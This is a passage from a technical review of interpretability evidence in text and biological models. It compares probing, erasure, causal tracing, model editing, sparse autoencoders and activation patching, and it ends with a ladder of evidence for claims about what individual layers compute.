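The probe detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, but erasing them did not harm word prediction at all. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered word prediction by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by about 4. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed word prediction, although six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

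The largest drop in performance, which came from erasing dependency information, is the hardest to interpret. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 directions to erase that information, and removing 738 random directions lowered performance nearly as much.

Erasing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. In the example above, suppose $p$ and $q$ are correlated. Once $p$ is gone, a new classifier can still partly predict it from $q$, so the procedure erases $q$ as well. The output then changes, and the network seems to use $p$ even though it only uses $q$. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy largely recovered for every property except dependencies.

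They also erased information about coarse parts of speech from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. When they masked the word to be predicted, erasure reduced performance most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the end of the network. On unmasked text, erasure had the largest effect at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points, although probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Probe accuracy by layer would therefore not have identified layer 3 in the first case or layer 11 in the second.

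The difference between masked and unmasked input could matter for ESM-2 too, since it trained on masked proteins but users normally embed unmasked ones.

### Locating a fact and editing it

If a layer stores a piece of information, that layer should be a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a text model with 28 layers, could complete correctly.

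To locate each fact they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Hase and colleagues then restored the original outputs of the feed-forward parts in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back:

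$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring layers 4 to 8 raised the probability to 0.47, for instance, their tracing effect would be about 0.5.

They then used ROME, which rewrites the feed-forward weights of one layer, to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

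Part of the reason is that average edit success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. The result shows that tracing did not help in choosing where to edit, but it does not show that tracing found the wrong place, because a strong edit may override a fact stored elsewhere. When they designed an editing task to resemble tracing more closely, the tracing effect was related to edit success, though the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

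Later work showed that a successful edit does not confirm where information is located either. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a text model with 1,024 attention heads answer more truthfully. They used probes to pick the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

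But the fixed vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so they may have been poor edits for the other heads. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 random heads they tried one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

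Patching, too, can show that a layer's internal state affects an answer without showing that the layer worked it out. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) asked five text models where in the cell a human protein is found, naming the protein by either its gene symbol or its database accession number. The models did poorly with accession numbers. Copying in an internal state from the gene-symbol prompt raised the share of cases in which the correct location ranked first from about 12% to between 38% and 63%. The patch worked best at 78% to 98% of depth, but a patch that close to the output may transfer an answer that earlier layers have already worked out. The paper concludes only that the copied state is sufficient to improve the answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise points out that patching a part of the network can affect the output even if that part's own weights don't implement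 the ability.

### The best single layer and the layer a classifier needs

The mismatch between layers that Cho and colleagues found in DNA models comes from 8,008 single-nucleotide variants in ClinVar, which they ran through the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer v2 and the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. For each variant they measured how far the vector at the changed position moved at layer $\ell$:

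$$s_\ell = \lVert \Delta h_\ell \rVert_2$$

The method gives one number per layer. In both the Nucleotide Transformer and Evo 2, the layer whose number predicted best by itself was in the middle of the network. The layer whose removal most harmed a classifier that used the numbers from all layers was fairly early in the Nucleotide Transformer and deep in Evo 2.

Removing a layer this way deletes one input to a separate classifier and leaves the DNA model unchanged. The result therefore shows how the information in different layers overlaps, but not which layer the DNA model relies on to predict nucleotides.

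Overlap between layers can also make an informative layer look unnecessary. Suppose a variant's harmfulness is $y = 2s + t$, where $s$ and $t$ are independent and have equal variance. Layers A and B both hold $s$, and layer C holds $t$.

| Layer | Variation in $y$ explained by this layer alone | Loss when a classifier on all three loses this layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 20 points |

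Layer C is the worst predictor by itself, but it is the only layer whose removal makes the classifier worse, because A and B can replace each other. Neighbouring layers in real networks often overlap in this way.

Cho and colleagues also used SHAP, which assigns credit to features using Shapley values, and its results agreed with those from the removals. This is some reassurance, since Shapley values divide credit between overlapping features instead of giving them none. In the example, A and B would each get 40 points of the explained variation and C only 20. But if five layers held $s$, each would get 16 points and C, with its 20, would again come first, so the agreement does not rule out overlap as the explanation.

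In the study, a single number from a middle layer of the Nucleotide Transformer beat the usual average of the last layer's vectors by 0.049 AUROC. Some of that gain may come from reading only the changed position rather than from the choice of layer. In Evo 2, the averaged vectors did about as well as the numbers from all layers combined.

A researcher could test what the network relies on by running it on the variant sequence and replacing one layer's vector at the changed position with the corresponding vector from the normal sequence. The researcher would then measure how far the predictions for the following nucleotides move back towards normal.

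### Sparse autoencoders and the layers people choose for them

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a layer's vectors into many simpler features without labels. It turns a vector $x$ into a longer list $z$ in which only the $k$ largest values are kept, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}_k\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - \mu) + b\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + \mu$$

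Here $\mu$ is the average vector, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Researchers who study a model's mechanisms usually have to pick a layer first, and their reasons can be informal. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company tried several layers of Evo 2 in a preliminary analysis and concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most interesting. Goodfire suggests that useful features may appear later than in text models because choosing among four nucleotides takes fewer final layers than choosing among thousands of words. This is plausible, but layer 26 would be a convenient place to look even if the explanation were wrong.

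In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, Goodfire studied layer 24 because probes there were best at identifying groups of bacteria. Goodfire averaged the layer's vectors for each of more than 2,400 species and found ten dimensions in which the distances between species matched their evolutionary distances, with a correlation of 0.98. For groups of species left out of the fit, the correlation was about 0.9. However, the frequencies of sequences of up to four nucleotides also predicted a species' position in these dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Much of the evolutionary structure in layer 24 may therefore reflect DNA composition, which related bacteria share. Goodfire did not intervene on these dimensions, so it is unknown whether Evo 2 uses them to predict DNA.

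Training a sparse autoencoder on every layer avoids an arbitrary choice of layer. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, did this for an 18-layer Geneformer and the 12-layer scGPT. Kendiukhov then tested whether the 20 genes that most activated each feature matched a known pathway, process or interaction in five databases. In Geneformer, the share of features with a match was 58.6% at layer 0, 45.4% at layer 8, 56.2% at layer 11 and 47.0% at the final layer.

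Kendiukhov interprets the dip in Geneformer's middle layers as a stage of abstract computation between simpler molecular processes and broader cellular programmes. But the databases contain only known biology, so a feature without a match could represent something unknown, something abstract, or nothing meaningful. In scGPT, the share of features with a match stayed between 28.7% and 33.9%, with no clear dip. This share measures how easily people can name a layer's features, not how useful the layer is, so the dip doesn't show that Geneformer's middle layers are its least useful.

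Kendiukhov then removed 50 well-annotated features from Geneformer's layer 11, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's predictions. The median feature affected predictions for its annotated genes 2.36 times as much as those for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, perhaps because the experiment replaced every gene's real activity level with the same value.

The Geneformer result comes from an intervention, but some of the difference follows from how the test was designed. The feature's annotation is based on the genes that activate it most, and removing a feature has the largest effect where it was active. A fairer control would remove a different feature that is equally active on the same genes. The test also covered only one layer of each model, so it cannot show that layer 11 is special.

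The features also did not reflect which genes control which others. When experimenters reduced the activity of 48 transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off), the features that responded matched the known targets of only three.

A companion study, *systematic evaluation of single cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), shows that a clear layer pattern can mislead. In the same two models, attention matched protein interactions in early layers and gene regulation in late layers. Yet removing the heads that seemed to encode regulation did not make the models perform worse. Other heads may have compensated, but you couldn't tell from the layer pattern alone that the models could do without these heads.

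### Changing the charge inside a folding model

The most thorough intervention in protein models is in *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), which studied ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. These models predict a protein's three-dimensional structure. Each has a long stack of blocks, called the trunk, that updates one vector for every residue and another for every pair of residues.

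They first looked for the blocks that determine whether a stretch of protein becomes a helix or a hairpin, which is two strands joined by a tight turn. They copied the trunk's vectors for a hairpin in one protein into a helical region of another, or copied helix vectors into a hairpin region. Patching both the residue vectors and the pair vectors in all 48 blocks produced the new shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. They then repeated the successful cases with only one block patched. In ESMFold and OpenFold, patching residue vectors worked best in early blocks, and patching pair vectors worked best in later ones.

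The experiment on electric charge is the most relevant to layer profiles. Opposite charges attract, which helps hold the two strands of a hairpin together. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones to get a charge direction, $v$. Projecting a residue's vector onto $v$ separated the two groups well throughout the trunk, so a layer profile would suggest that information about charge is present in every layer.

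They then took proteins with two neighbouring helices and, without changing the sequence, shifted one helix towards positive charge and the other towards negative:

$$s_i' = s_i + \alpha v \quad \text{(first helix)}, \qquad s_i' = s_i - \alpha v \quad \text{(second helix)}$$

Changing charge in the residue vectors caused hairpins to form in all three models, but mainly when the change was made in the early blocks. Charge was also readable in late blocks, but changing it there had much less effect.

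Several controls support the idea that charge itself matters. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart. Larger shifts had larger effects, and shifts of the same size in random directions had weaker ones. Lu and colleagues also disabled the pathway that carries information from residue vectors to pair vectors. Disabling it in the early blocks almost completely stopped a patched hairpin from forming, while disabling it after about block 12 made no difference. The late residue vectors therefore seem to have little influence because the necessary information has already reached the pair vectors.

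Distance between residues had the opposite profile. A linear probe on the pair vectors explained little of its variation at the start but about 90% in late blocks. Changing the vectors along the probe's direction produced hairpins most often in the middle and late blocks. Here the probe and the intervention worked best in roughly the same part of the network.

The shifts were large, at 3 standard deviations for charge and 20 for distance, so some altered vectors may be unlike any that occur naturally. Some predicted structures also had broken chains or overlapping atoms. Excluding these structures lowered the success rate but didn't change the general pattern. In Boltz-1, pair vectors remained effective from block 3 to block 47, so calling that stage "late" fits the other two models better.

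In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used decoding and found a compatible division of labour between ESMFold's ESM-2 component and its trunk. Adding trunk features to those from the last ESM-2 layer raised the AUROC for residue contacts by 0.318, while properties of single residues were already readable from ESM-2. Within the trunk, the signal for catalytic sites weakened with depth as the signal for residue burial strengthened.

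These results concern the trunk and do not show which layers of ESM-2 matter. A folding model is also easier to test than a language model in one respect, because it outputs a structure, which should depend on charge and distance. To test ESM-2 itself, researchers have to choose a property that should affect amino-acid probabilities.

### Tracing two predictions through protein language models

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a simple prediction made by the six-layer ESM-2. Nearly all proteins are made with methionine as their first residue, and the model predicts methionine when that residue is hidden. They switched off each layer's attention and feed-forward parts in turn at the hidden position. Only the attention part of layer 6 mattered in most proteins, and without it the prediction failed in 91% of sequences.

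Layer 6 depends on earlier layers to compute the rule. When Jedryszek and Crook switched off parts of the model at every position, they found that the feed-forward parts of layers 1, 2 and 4 were also essential. These layers prepare the vectors at the start marker and the hidden position, and a head in layer 6 then uses both to retrieve a signal for methionine from the start marker. In a test of two heads, the one in layer 1 alone kept the prediction in 50% of sequences and the one in layer 6 alone in 5%. When the layer 6 head could use the layer 1 head's output, the two kept the prediction in 100%.

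The model also predicted methionine for most of 500 proteins that begin with another residue. It had learned to predict methionine by default at the first position rather than infer the residue from the rest of the protein, which correct predictions alone would not have revealed.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, provide better evidence for a specific role of the middle layers. They studied how ESM3 and ESM C fill in a hidden residue when the same segment, or a slightly mutated copy, occurs elsewhere in the protein. For each protein they made a second version in which similar amino acids replaced those in the other copy, so that it no longer gave the answer away. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of heads and feed-forward parts that could do the task while all other parts received their values from the altered protein. They measured how much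 of the performance a circuit $c$ preserved:

$$F(c) = \frac{L(c) - L_{\text{altered}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average log-probability of the correct residue, measured with the circuit, with every part altered, and with the full model. In ESM3, about 14% of the parts preserved more than 85% of the performance on exact repeats, and about 17% did so on mutated repeats.

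In early layers, attention heads that attend a fixed distance along the sequence and neurons that respond to similar amino acids build context. In the middle layers, a small group of heads called induction heads finds the matching position in the other copy of the repeat and copies its residue. These heads are the first components to directly raise the probability of the correct residue. Late feed-forward components then adjust the probabilities.

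This result supports a claim that middle layers do something important, but only for one task and only together with the layers around them. The circuit for mutated repeats included most of the feed-forward parts at all depths, so the small percentage does not mean that most layers are unused. Pomerants and colleagues also analysed only proteins for which the model gave the right answer, which were about 79% of cases on mutated repeats.

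Interventions on features of DNA models were less advanced in February 2025, when Goodfire reported early signs that changing Evo 2's features could influence the DNA it generates. Goodfire said that steering Evo 2 this way was much harder than steering a text model.

### A ladder of evidence

Each kind of evidence in the table supports a stronger statement about a property P and a layer $l$ than the kind above it does.

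| Evidence | What one can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding: a probe predicts P from layer $l$ on new data | P is readable at layer $l$ with this probe | whether the model learned it, and whether anything uses it |
| Controls: the probe does better than on a random copy of the network, on simple sequence features or with random labels | training made P easier to read at layer $l$ | whether the model uses it |
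| Removal: erasing P or skipping layer $l$ harms the output more than a matched random removal | the output depends on something removed there | whether that was P or something correlated with it |
| Targeted intervention: changing P at layer $l$ changes the output in the predicted direction and by a graded amount | P at layer $l$ can influence the output | whether other layers would work as well, and where the model computed P |
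| Replication: the effect recurs with other proteins, methods and models | the mechanism holds across the range tested | whether it holds beyond that range |

Unlike the controls in the second row, the interventions below them test whether the trained model uses a property. The trained model could use a property even if it is just as readable from a model with random weights.

As with layer skipping, a removal that does no harm is only weak evidence that the removed part is unimportant, because other layers may compensate. Patching can mislead in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore asks for all four of these results before accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

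The claim that layer $l$ computes P needs more evidence than any single row provides. P should be hard to read before the layer and easy to read after it, with more than one kind of probe, and blocking the layer's update should prevent P from appearing. When Lu and colleagues blocked the pathway from residue to pair vectors, the pair vectors no longer took on the pattern of the patched hairpin. This is good evidence for where the transfer happens, but it only narrows the location to a range of about ten blocks.

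Most of the layer-wise profiles in protein research provide only the evidence in the first or second row of the table. The early peak for GFP brightness is one example. To show that ESM-2 uses this information, a researcher could find the direction that predicts brightness at an early layer, shift the vectors along it, and test whether the model's probabilities move towards the residues found in brighter or dimmer mutants. Comparing the result with the same shift at later layers and with shifts along random directions would show whether the effect is specific to the early layer and the brightness direction.
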